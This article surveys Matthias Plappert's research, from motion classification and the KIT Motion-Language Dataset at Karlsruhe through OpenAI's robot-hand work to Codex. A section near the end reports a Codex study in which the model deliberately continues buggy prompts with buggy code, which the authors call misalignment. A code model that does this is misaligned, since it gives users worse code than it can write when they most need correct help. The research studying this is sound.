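# Matthias Plappert: research career from Karlsruhe to OpenAI robotics and Codex

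## Career outline and research at Karlsruhe: human motion, language and keras-rl

Matthias Plappert is a machine learning researcher who has worked on human motion, robot control and language models that write code. He studied at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and did his early research there in the High Performance Humanoid Technologies lab (H2T), which Tamim Asfour leads. His bachelor's thesis dates from the summer of 2015, and his papers with the lab came out in 2016 and 2017. After Karlsruhe he worked at OpenAI, on reinforcement learning and robot hands and later on Codex, a 2021 model that writes code. His public profile also lists GitHub as a former employer.

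### Labelling recorded movements

H2T works on humanoid robots, and one way to program such a robot is to have it imitate a person performing the task. Research on this needs recordings of human movement. By 2015 the lab's own collection, the KIT Whole-Body Human Motion Database, held 4,457 recordings totaling about nine hours and twenty minutes. People tagged each recording by hand with words such as "walk" or "left", which was slow, and two people would often tag the same movement differently. In his bachelor's thesis, *Classification of Human Whole-Body Motion using Hidden Markov Models* (2016), Plappert set out to automate the tagging. He wrote it between May and August 2015, and it appeared online in May 2016.

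The raw input comes from infrared cameras that track 56 reflective markers on a person's body 100 times a second. Software fits a standard model of the human body, the Master Motor Map, to the markers to get joint angles and the body's overall position and orientation. From these Plappert derived further quantities, such as the centre of mass and hand velocity, bringing the total to 29 candidate features, or 702 numbers per frame. He measured positions relative to where the person stood and faced at the start, so that the same run toward a different corner of the room would not look like a different movement.

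Most of those numbers were unnecessary. Plappert repeatedly removed the feature whose loss did the least harm and settled on 22 numbers: the position, velocity and rotation of the body's root (a fixed point near the hips), the overall size of that rotation, and the positions of the hands and feet. He removed the joint accelerations, velocities and angles first, presumably because the hand and foot positions already contain the same information.

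The classifier itself rests on hidden Markov models. Such a model treats a movement as a walk through a few hidden states. For a wave these might correspond to raising the arm, swinging it and lowering it, although nobody tells the model so. At each time step t the model is in some state z, moves to the next state with a certain probability, and produces an observation o (here the 22 numbers) from a bell-shaped distribution that belongs to the state. The probability of a whole sequence of states and observations is then a product:

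p(o₁…o_T, z₁…z_T) = p(z₁) · ∏ p(z_t | z_{t−1}) · ∏ p(o_t | z_t)

Training adjusts the probabilities until the example movements become likely. To score a new recording, an algorithm sums this product over all possible state sequences, which gives the recording's likelihood under the model. The simplest classifier has one model for each type of movement, such as running or kicking, and picks the one that gives the recording the highest likelihood.

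A recording usually needs several tags, though, such as "kick", "left foot" and "high". Plappert tried two systems for assigning them. The "power set" system treats every combination of tags as a separate class with its own model. The "multi-label" system has one model per tag, and a further classifier (logistic regression worked best) uses the likelihoods from all the models to predict whether each tag applies. This classifier is essential, because when Plappert simply took the tag with the highest likelihood, the system got the full set of tags right for about 1% of recordings.

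He tested both systems on 454 recordings of ten people, labelled with 49 tags in 54 combinations, training on two thirds of the data and testing on the remaining third in rotation. The power set system got every tag right on all but 9 recordings (98.02%), and the multi-label system on all but 30 (93.39%). The 98.02% came from factorial hidden Markov models, a richer variant in which several chains of states run in parallel. Ordinary models reached 97.80%, one recording fewer. In a timing test, the ordinary models took 49 seconds and the two-chain variant took 741, so Plappert recommended the ordinary ones.

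These results are good, but the test was rather easy. Plappert chose the features and settings on the same 454 recordings that he used for the final evaluation, and the reported figures are the best of 48 configurations for one system and 288 for the other. He balanced the thirds by tag and not by person, so the same ten people could appear in both training and testing. He pointed out that the power set system is inherently limited, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every new tag and each combination needs its own examples. He thought the multi-label system was more promising for a large database.

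### The KIT Motion-Language Dataset

Anyone searching the database by tag must also know which tags exist. Descriptions such as "A person wipes the table with their right hand 5 times" avoid this problem and hold more detail. Researchers had been linking movement to sentences for years, but they used small private datasets that nobody else could test against. Plappert, Mandery and Asfour (2016) introduced an open dataset in *The KIT Motion-Language Dataset*. Plappert is the first author, but the paper does not list each author's contributions.

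The recordings came mainly from the KIT database and the motion capture database of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh. The two databases are not directly compatible, because KIT uses 56 markers at 100 frames a second and CMU uses 41 markers at 60 or 120. The Master Motor Map converts both to a common format. For each source, its software places virtual markers on the body model where the real ones sat on the person, then searches for the pose that minimises the squared distance between real and virtual markers. The output is always six numbers for the position and orientation of the body and 44 joint angles, so researchers can use it without dealing with marker sets.

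The team collected the sentences through a website they built, the Motion Annotation Tool. It showed volunteers a moving stick figure, which they could rotate and zoom, and asked for one complete English sentence. Simple checks on length, spelling and punctuation kept out the worst entries. Early users wanted to know how many sentences they had written, but a bare count was discouraging next to thousands of recordings, so the team added levels. Volunteers started as Novices and became Research Assistants after ten sentences. Reaching Junior Scientist and then Senior Scientist took progressively more work. A leader board ranked everyone. Plappert and his colleagues believed the levels and leader board mattered a great deal to the project's success, though their evidence is conversations with volunteers and their own experience.

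At first, the tool showed volunteers a recording picked at random from those with the fewest sentences. But the lab had recorded much more walking than dancing or kicking, so volunteers mostly described more walking. Some existing sentences were also faulty. To address both problems, the team used a language model to select which recording to show next.

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word in a text. This one was a 4-gram model, which looks only at the three words before and gets its probabilities by counting how often each word followed them in the sentences collected so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words gives P(a), the probability of a whole sentence a. Its perplexity, for a sentence of n words, is

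perplexity(a) = P(a)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model could predict every word with certainty. If a sentence has five words and the model gives each a probability of one half, then P(a) is 1/32 and the perplexity is 2. If one of those words instead has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity rises to about 7. Every hour, the tool recalculated the average perplexity of all sentences attached to each recording. It picked recordings with probability proportional to that average, so a recording with an average of 100 was forty times as likely to be picked as one with an average of 2.5.

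The perplexity scores separate ordinary descriptions from odd ones. "A person walks in a circle to the right" had the lowest score in the collection, at 2.38. "Slow walking motion", which is not a sentence, had the highest, at 1,160.68, and "this motion is broken" scored 469.69. But "he walks straight", a perfectly good description, scored 422.22 because few other volunteers wrote "he". The scores don't distinguish between rare movements, bad English and unusual phrasing. That is tolerable here, since the worst outcome is an unnecessary extra sentence.

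After the switch to this method on 25 April 2016, both the average perplexity and its spread fell noticeably, and Plappert and colleagues took this as a clear demonstration that the method works. The evidence is weaker than that, because some decline was to be expected. The method sends volunteers to the recordings with the highest perplexity, where a new, more conventional sentence will tend to lower the average, and each new sentence is also added to the model's training text. The paper doesn't test whether a system trained on the resulting data handles rare movements better, which would have been a better test of the method.

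The dataset's release of 10 October 2016 had 3,911 recordings, totalling 11.23 hours, and 6,278 sentences by 110 volunteers. CMU contributed 1,711 of the recordings. The English is somewhat unusual, as 5,270 of the sentences came from volunteers in Germany, many of them staff and students in Karlsruhe, and the vocabulary is only 1,623 words. The team hoped the dataset would keep growing, but it hardly did. The latest release on the download page of KIT (2016), dated 22 June 2017, has the same number of recordings and 75 more sentences.

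### From movement to sentence and back

Once they had the data, Plappert, Mandery and Asfour built a system that describes movements in words and generates movements from descriptions. For this system, presented in *Learning a bidirectional mapping between human whole-body motion and natural language* (2017), they switched from hidden Markov models to neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training repeatedly compares its output with the correct answer and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. A recurrent network, which is suited to sequences, processes one element at a time and carries a summary of the previous elements to the next step.

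The bidirectional system consists of two networks, which the team trained separately and which share no weights. Each has an encoder that compresses the input into a list of 128 numbers, called the context vector, and a decoder that turns this vector into output step by step.

To turn movement into language, the encoder reads 44 joint angles per frame, at ten frames a second. The decoder is a more capable language model than the 4-gram counter. At each step it gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the movement and all the words so far. Always choosing the most likely word can lead to a poor sentence, so the system keeps the five best partial sentences at each step and ranks the finished ones by probability, a method called beam search.

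Going from language to motion is harder because the decoder can't choose a pose from a fixed list, as it can with words. Instead, it outputs a blend of 20 bell curves over the joint angles, along with the probability that the movement is still going on, and the system draws the next frame at random from that distribution. This network needed 5.4 million weights, compared with 0.8 million for the motion-to-language network. On a single consumer graphics card, it took about 24 hours to train, compared with about five for the other.

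The team left out recordings of 30 seconds or longer and worked with 2,846 recordings and 6,187 sentences. The full dataset had over a thousand more recordings but only 91 more sentences, so nearly all of the unused recordings evidently had no description yet. The team used 80 per cent of the data for training and 10 per cent each for validation and testing.

The team graded the sentences with BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many words and short word sequences a text shares with human reference texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The top-ranked sentences scored 0.387 on the training data and 0.338 on the test data. These scores are low for translation, but two correct descriptions of the same motion, such as "a human walks" and "someone takes a couple of steps", can share almost no words. The small gap between the scores is more informative, since a network that had merely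 memorised its examples would do far worse on new ones. However, the KIT database usually contains several takes of the same movement, so a test recording may well have been nearly identical to one in the training data.

No comparable score exists for movements, and the team judged a study with human raters too expensive. Instead, they turned a sentence into a movement, had the other network describe that movement, and scored the description. The top-ranked movements scored 0.249 on the test data. Plappert and colleagues reported that this method retains about 65% of the baseline performance on average, but their baseline was the training score of 0.387. Compared with the test score of 0.338, the top-ranked movements retain about 74%. This method gives high scores to movements that the second network recognises, and that network might recognise a wave that no person would find convincing.

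In the examples, the system distinguished left hand from right and fast walking from slow, and it also followed such instructions when generating movements. It produced waves with a plausible number of repetitions, but asking for a specific number had no effect. Other failures came from the choice of input. The networks received only joint angles, although the thesis had found these expendable and the position of the body important. As a result, the generated figure never moved through space, and when it squatted, its feet rose instead of its hips dropping. The data didn't represent objects either, so a hand wiping an imaginary table drifted off its surface, and the networks treated wiping and stirring as much the same. The team named contact with objects and the physics of balance as the main work still to do.

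### keras-rl

Learning from recordings requires someone to demonstrate the movement, whereas in reinforcement learning a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each one, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that lead to more reward. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns what it observes into its next action.

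Plappert's *keras-rl* (2016) is an open-source Python library of reinforcement learning algorithms that works with Keras, a popular toolkit for building neural networks. He wrote in its documentation that he developed the foundation during his work at H2T in Karlsruhe and later turned it into a general-purpose library. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to 2 July 2016. By 17 October, the date of the archived version *matthiasplappert/keras-rl* (2016), the list of creators already included people from outside Karlsruhe.

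A keras-rl user chooses an environment, typically from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test problems, or writes one. The user then builds a neural network in Keras and chooses a memory that stores past experience and a rule for exploration. These go into an agent, which contains the learning algorithm. As keras-rl's *Available Agents* explains, the agents share a common interface, so users can easily switch algorithms if the new one can handle the type of action. One command then trains the agent for a given number of steps.

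Exploration matters because an agent that always takes the action that currently looks best may never discover a better one. Under the usual rule in keras-rl, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. In an example from the technical publisher Packt, ε falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 over 10,000 steps, so every action is random at the start and about 55% are random halfway through.

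The best-known algorithm in the library is deep Q-learning. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ for every step of delay. After each action there is new evidence about what the estimate should have been:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there.

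In the library's introductory example, a cart must balance a pole by moving left or right and earns a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network estimates the value of "right" at 5.0, the agent goes right, and the pole stays up. In the new situation the network estimates "left" at 4.5 and "right" at 6.0. With γ = 0.9 the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.4, so the estimate of 5.0 was 1.4 too low. In a table of values with a step size of 0.1, the entry would rise to 5.14. A network has no separate entry to change, so training shifts all its weights slightly to bring the output closer to 6.4, which also changes the estimates for similar situations. If the pole had fallen and ended the episode, the target would be the last reward alone, because there would be no future rewards to add.

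Two additions keep training stable. The agent learns from random batches drawn from its memory, because consecutive moments are too similar to train on well. It also uses an older copy of the network to estimate the values for the new situation, so that the target does not shift with every update.

The targets still tend to be too high, because the maximum of several uncertain estimates is often an overestimate. Double Q-learning, also in the library, uses the current network to choose the action and the older copy to estimate its value. If the current network rates "left" highest in the example, the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, and the estimate of 5.0 hardly changes.

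All of this assumes a short list of actions to compare. A robot's joint, however, can take any position in a continuous range. For such cases, keras-rl has other methods, including deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), in which a second network learns to output the action directly. Plappert went on to study problems of this kind at OpenAI.

The early version of keras-rl had working examples but, as Plappert admitted, almost no documentation. It still found users. The repository has more than 5,500 stars, which are similar to bookmarks, and Ecosyste.ms lists 41 code contributors. The repository now belongs to a GitHub organisation of the same name, and Plappert's account holds only a copy.

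The library is no longer actively developed. The last recorded change to its repository was in September 2023, and the security company Snyk rates the project as inactive on its *keras-rl* page. Users proposed bug fixes in 2019 and 2020 that had still not been accepted or rejected years later, according to keras-rl's *Pull requests* list. One developer created keras-rl2, an adaptation of the code for version 2 of TensorFlow, the Google software on which Keras runs, and closed that project to further changes in May 2021.

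## Reinforcement learning and robot hands at OpenAI

Plappert's first known work at OpenAI is *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, June 2017). The January 2018 revision lists KIT as an affiliation for him but gives an openai.com email address, and Tamim Asfour, the head of his Karlsruhe lab, is a co-author. Plappert also co-wrote OpenAI Baselines, a 2017 collection of reinforcement learning programs. He was therefore working with OpenAI by 2017, but his publications don't show when he started or what his first position was.

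### Noise in the weights

The 2017 paper is about improving how agents explore. When actions are continuous, an agent usually explores by adding a random number to the action π(s) that its policy π would choose in situation s. Because it draws a new number at every step, it may act differently each time it meets the same situation, and many of the random changes cancel out.

Plappert and his co-authors disturbed the weights of the policy network instead:

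θ̃ = θ + N(0, σ²I)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and each weight gets its own random number from a bell curve of width σ. The agent draws these numbers once, at the start of an episode, and keeps them until the end. During the episode, its slightly different policy always responds to the same situation in the same way.

The difficulty is choosing σ. A change of 0.1 in every weight may have no visible effect on one network and ruin another, and a network's sensitivity changes during training. The team therefore measured the effect on behaviour, as a distance d between the actions of the disturbed and undisturbed policies, and adjusted σ to keep d near a chosen limit δ:

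σ ← ασ if d ≤ δ, otherwise σ ← σ/α (with α above 1)

With α = 1.01, for example, σ grows by 1% whenever the disturbed policy behaves too much like the original and shrinks by about 1% whenever it differs too much.

On 21 Atari games, noise in the weights often led to higher scores than noise in the actions, especially in games such as Enduro and Freeway that require consistent behaviour. In the others, the two performed about equally well. The team scored the agents while they were still exploring, so part of the gain may have come from random actions lowering the scores of agents with action noise. The clearest successes came in simulated control tasks with rare rewards. In two of them, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill, DDPG learned only with noise in the weights, because it never found a reward with any other kind of noise.

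The method did not help everywhere. Many standard control tasks needed so little exploration that DDPG learned them with no noise. The method also failed on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that is notoriously hard to explore, and on a task in which a simulated swimmer gathers objects. One of the most favourable results came from a row of positions with a tiny reward at the near end and a large one at the far end, where weight noise found the large reward far sooner than action noise. Plappert and colleagues cautioned that the best strategy there is always to go right, which a policy with a constant bias can easily find by chance. They expected less benefit where the best action depends on the situation.

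### Learning from failed attempts

Rewards in robotics are often rare, because it is easy to check whether a box is in the right place but hard to score every movement on the way. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) released a set of simulated tasks with such rewards in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*. In four of them, a robot arm reaches for a point, pushes a box, slides a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or picks up a box and moves it. In the others, a five-fingered hand moves its fingertips to given positions or manipulates a block, an egg or a pen. The goal changes from one episode to the next, so the policy receives it as an extra input. The reward is −1 at each step where the goal is unmet and 0 when it is met.

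Suppose the puck should stop 80 cm away but stops at 50 cm. Every step has earned −1, as if the arm had never touched the puck, so the agent has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a technique that stores the attempt again with 50 cm as the goal and recomputes the rewards, so the failed shot now counts as a success. Since the same network handles every goal, practice on the spots that the puck reached by accident also improves its aim at the others.

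This relabelling helped DDPG greatly, as it often learned nothing on the hand tasks without it. Surprisingly, DDPG with relabelling worked better with the all-or-nothing reward than with one that improved as the object neared its goal. Plappert and colleagues suggested that the simpler reward is easier for a network to predict. They also thought that a reward for closeness encourages the agent to start turning an object at once, when getting a good grip first might work better. Even with relabelling, the agent did not fully master the pen task.

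### Turning a block

The simulated hand is a model of the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand in which 20 motors pull on tendons to move 24 joints. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to control the physical hand. Plappert is one of the paper's 16 authors, who are listed alphabetically without a breakdown of their contributions.

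The hand must turn a block lying on its palm to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a target orientation, after which it immediately gets a new target. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or reaches 50 targets in a row.

Learning this took about 100 years of practice, so all of it happened in simulation, where 6,144 processor cores generated about two years of experience per hour. The reward at each step was

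r_t = d_t − d_{t+1}

where d is the angle between the block and its target, plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block. A quarter turn starts 1.57 radians from the target, so getting within 0.4 earns 1.17 for the turning and 5 for arriving. Wobbling back and forth earns nothing extra, because every turn away from the target costs as much as the turn back brings in.

The simulator was only a rough copy of the real hand. It applied force directly to the joints instead of through tendons, for instance, and treated the soft fingertips as rigid. A policy can easily come to depend on such errors. The team's answer was domain randomization, which means training on many different simulators instead of one. At the start of each episode the program draws a set of physical properties λ from a distribution P, and training looks for the weights θ with the highest average reward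 R:

maximise E_{λ∼P}[R(θ, λ)]

The block's size varied by up to 5% either way, friction by 30% and masses by 50%. The program also delayed some motor commands, added slack to the joints, gave the block small random pushes and briefly hid the tracking markers on the fingertips. A policy that works under all these conditions is more likely to work on the real hand, even if no single simulator matches it.

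The policy was a recurrent network with a memory of what had happened so far in the trial. The properties of the hand and block stayed the same throughout each trial, so the policy could infer them from the first few movements. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that after five seconds they could predict from the memory, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, the policy with memory achieved a median of 13 rotations, compared with 3.5 for one without.

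The team first located the block with markers and a motion capture system. They then trained a second network to estimate the block's position and orientation from three ordinary cameras. This network learned only from computer-generated images with random colours, lighting and camera positions. On real photographs it was off by about 5 degrees and 9 mm on average. The team still needed motion capture to locate the hand's fingertips.

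| Test (ten trials each on the real hand) | Mean successes in a row | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Block, motion capture | 18.8 | 13 |
| Block, cameras | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| Block, motion capture, one wrist joint locked | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| Eight-sided prism, motion capture | 7.8 | 5 |
| Block, motion capture, trained without randomization | 1.1 | 0 |

The effect of randomization is clear. Smaller differences mean little, because individual trials with the same policy ranged from 1 success to 50. The drop from block to prism is more informative, since the team had already given the policy extra training on the prism. They never got more than a few rotations in a row with a ball.

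### The Rubik's cube

The block result was also fragile. When the team later ran the same policy on its modified hardware, the median fell from 13 successes to 2. Choosing the random ranges by hand had taken months and evidently had to be redone whenever the robot changed. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the choice of ranges in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. They credit Plappert, Marcin Andrychowicz and Raphael Ribas in their contribution statement with the first version of the method, automatic domain randomization.

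Each physical property i has a range from φᵢᴸ to φᵢᴴ, and the simulator picks a value from it at random. At first both ends sit at the value measured on the real robot, so there is only one environment. The algorithm then repeatedly does the following:

1. It picks one end of one range, sets that property to exactly this value and draws all the others as usual.
2. It runs the policy and records how many goals it reaches.
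3. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves the end outward by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end inward.

The training gets harder only as fast as the policy improves. By the end, the cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 cm and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s², against about 9.8 on Earth. To measure the overall spread, the team averaged the logarithms of the widths of all d ranges:

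H = (1/d) · Σ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ)

On the block task, a policy trained for two weeks with automatic ranges had a median of 11.5 successes on the real hand, compared with 1 for a policy trained equally long with the old manual ranges. A policy that trained for much longer reached 42.

A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, worked out which faces of the cube to turn and in what order. The neural network only carried out the moves, either by turning the top face 90 degrees or by flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. It accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months.

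For the test, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it by following a fixed random sequence, which is as hard as solving the cube from the scrambled state. The sequence had 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, 43 steps in all. Half of it, 22 steps, corresponds to a cube that needs 15 quarter turns to solve.

| Training | Source of the face angles | Mean steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
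|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months (best policy) | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Two out of ten is a very rough estimate, compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. The test is also severe, because a hand that completes each step 96% of the time will complete 43 in a row only about 17% of the time. The 26 quarter turns are the most any cube can require, so nearly all scrambled cubes are easier.

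The paper's title and abstract give a more favourable picture. "Solving Rubik's Cube" suggests that the network worked out the puzzle, and the abstract doesn't mention the conventional solver, the sensors in the cube or the success rates. A reader who stops there could easily think that the hand usually succeeds, by sight and without outside help. Later in the paper, Akkaya and colleagues write that software for finding the moves already exists and that "the key problem is thus about sensing and control", and they report the sensors and the failures in full. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't justify the title, which is all that many people will have read.

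The policy adapts during a trial. In simulation, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which averaged around four seconds. When the team erased its memory partway through, it slowed down and then sped up again. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined. The real hand could still turn and flip the cube with a rubber glove on or several fingers tied together, though the team did not measure how well.

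Plappert contributed to the first version of automatic domain randomization and to the reinforcement learning setup, and he helped write the paper. He was also one of six people who led parts of the project and set its research directions.

### Alice and Bob

Automatic domain randomization varied the physics, but people still had to choose the goals. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) used a second agent to choose them. They worked entirely in simulation, with a robot arm and objects on a table.

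One agent, Alice, moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, and their final arrangement becomes the goal. The other agent, Bob, starts from the original arrangement and has to reproduce Alice's. Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails and none if Bob succeeds, plus a small reward for setting a valid goal, so training pushes Alice toward goals that are slightly too hard for Bob. Every goal is achievable, because Alice has just reached it with the same kind of arm.

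When Bob fails, the training program also uses Alice's movements as a demonstration for Bob to imitate. Like hindsight replay, this treats whatever arrangement resulted as if it had been the goal. Without these demonstrations, Bob failed every test task.

Bob could push, flip, lift and stack one or two blocks without having trained on these tasks directly. Policies that did train on them didn't learn to lift or stack, even when the team increased the difficulty gradually. After a larger training run with up to ten objects of varied shapes, a single policy could also set a table and do simple puzzles, with varying success. It had trouble with rolling balls, curved pieces and stacks of more than three blocks.

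The paper lists its authors in random order, so Plappert's being listed first does not reflect how much he contributed. Hyeonwoo Noh and Lilian Weng designed the algorithm. Plappert helped build the simulated environments, was one of five people who led parts of the project, and managed the team with Ilge Akkaya and Wojciech Zaremba.

### The closing of the robotics team

Plappert and colleagues planned to move the method to physical robots, but OpenAI had closed the team by the time their paper appeared in January 2021. Shao (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, dates the closure to 2020. Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, later said OpenAI closed the team because there was too little robot data and other methods offered a more efficient path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. The robot hand illustrates the lack of data.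 Simulation could supply 13,000 years of practice with a cube, but a new object could require another model and more training. Language models, by contrast, could learn from the vast amount of text people had already written.

OpenAI set up a new robotics team in 2024. In November 2026, Shao reported that the company had disbanded this team too and moved its researchers into the main research group, because its general-purpose models could now control robots directly.

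## Language models for code and mathematics at OpenAI

After the robotics team closed, Plappert worked on language models. In 2021 he co-wrote one paper about a model that writes programs and another about school mathematics. Some of his robotics colleagues also changed fields. Eight of the 18 people who wrote the Rubik's cube paper, including Plappert, were among the 58 who wrote the paper on code, according to the author lists in dblp's *Matthias Plappert*. Zaremba, who had led the robotics work, was by then head of the language and code generation teams, according to the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Wojciech Zaremba*.

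### Training a model on code

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could write simple programs although nobody had trained it to. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested how much better a specialised model, which they called Codex, would be. Plappert is the 29th author, and the paper lists the first six as equal contributors. Its main text and acknowledgements do not describe what he did.

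The team made Codex by fine-tuning GPT models with up to 12 billion weights, which means they took trained models and continued training them on narrower material. They used Python code collected in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. As before, the models were trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Python marks its structure with runs of spaces, which took many of GPT's tokens to represent, so the team added tokens for runs of different lengths. This reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%.

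Starting from GPT helped less than the team had expected. It made training faster, but a model trained on the code from scratch ended up just as good. Chen and colleagues suspected that the code dataset was so large that GPT's earlier training added little.

### Scoring programs by running them

In Karlsruhe, Plappert's team had used BLEU to score sentences by their overlap with reference texts. BLEU works badly for programs because two correct programs can look quite different, and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs from Codex often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

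The Codex team evaluated the model by running the programs it wrote. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 problems, each asking for one Python function. The model is given the function's name, its inputs and a description in English, often with examples, and writes the rest. The function then has to pass a set of unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, which call it with particular inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The team wrote all the problems by hand because GitHub has many solutions to published problems, and these might have been in Codex's training data. They ran the programs in a sealed-off environment in case any were harmful.

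The main score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k programs per problem and see whether any pass, but the result then depends heavily on luck. The team generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. Suppose that n is 10, that 2 of the 10 programs pass, and that k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five programs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

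The paper includes a proof that the formula above is right on average. A simpler calculation gives results that are too low on average. It assumes that each program passes with probability 0.2, so the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67.

The team also trained a second version, Codex-S, on about 50,000 further problems that resemble HumanEval more closely than ordinary GitHub files do. Some came from programming contests and the rest from functions in open-source projects. The team had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and dropped those it never solved, judging them too hard or too vaguely worded.

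| Model | Solved with one program | Solved with up to 100 programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | near 0% (smaller GPT models) |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million weights | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion weights | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion weights | 37.7% | 77.5% |

GPT-J is an open model from outside OpenAI whose training text included some code. A Codex model with a twentieth of its weights did slightly better, so training on the right material was worth a great deal of size. (The paper's abstract gives 70.2% for Codex with 100 programs, a little below the figure in its detailed results.)

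Codex solved many more problems with 100 programs than with one because many problems were difficult for it but not impossible. One problem was to write a function that undoes a simple scrambling of text. A single program from Codex had a 0.5% chance of solving it, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed was 39%. The team made the attempts more varied by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses unlikely tokens.

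The higher scores assume a way to identify a working program. HumanEval's tests do this, but a programmer who wants a suggestion in the middle of a line has no tests for it. The team's best substitute was to generate 100 programs and choose the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. With Codex-S, this solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 77.5% when the tests selected the program.

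HumanEval is also fairly easy. Chen and colleagues compared its problems to simple interview questions and wrote that a strong student finishing an introductory course should solve more of them than Codex. On APPS, a collection of harder problems, Codex solved about 4% of the introductory problems when it generated one program for each, and 25% when it generated 1,000. It solved 0.02% of the competition problems with one program and 3% with 1,000.

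The model had particular trouble with long instructions. When the team tested it on artificial problems made by chaining simple steps, such as "convert the string to lowercase", each extra step cut its success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can chain two such steps can usually chain ten.

As in Plappert's work on movement, the team also trained a model for the reverse task, writing descriptions of code. They graded 1,640 of its descriptions by hand and accepted 20.3%. Some of the failures reflected the habits of programmers on GitHub, including the description "I just found this function online."

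### Prompting with buggy code

Codex learned to continue code as people on GitHub would, so it might well continue bad code with more bad code. Chen and colleagues tested whether it did, treating this as a question of alignment, that is, of whether a system does what its user wants.

The researchers took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a solution to each with a subtle but ordinary bug, such as counting one step too few or mistyping a character. The buggy code often ran without an error message. Codex then attempted 158 HumanEval problems. In one condition, three other problems with correct solutions came before the new problem. In another, the three solutions had bugs, and in a third there were no examples. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code was faulty.

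Codex wrote worse code when prompted with buggy examples than with correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing the model to write correct code helped only a little. It also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned and not merely incompetent. They define a model as misaligned if it produces one thing when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce what the user wants and can tell when the user wants one or the other. There is good evidence that Codex could produce better code, because the same model solved more of the same problems after correct examples. The evidence that it could tell when a user did not want bugs is weaker, because the team inferred this from an assumption that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to recognise the instruction to write correct code.

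The team also considered whether buggy examples might be so unusual that they simply confuse the model. They thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen typical bugs. The growing gap gives their view some support, because larger models are presumably harder to confuse. It is also consistent with larger models being better at matching both the good and bad code they are given.

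The effect is bad for users because people with bugs in their code most need correct suggestions. The team did not expect serious harm from models of that time, but predicted that the problem would probably persist or get worse if models trained in the same way were given more data, weights and training. Their suggested remedies included removing buggy code from the training data and training the model further on people's ratings of its answers.

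### Ranking solutions to word problems

Codex-S had shown how much a model can gain from making many attempts if the good ones can be identified. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a second model to identify good solutions to maths problems. Plappert is the seventh of the paper's 12 authors, but this indicates little about his role because the third to eighth names are in alphabetical order. The paper has no statement of contributions.

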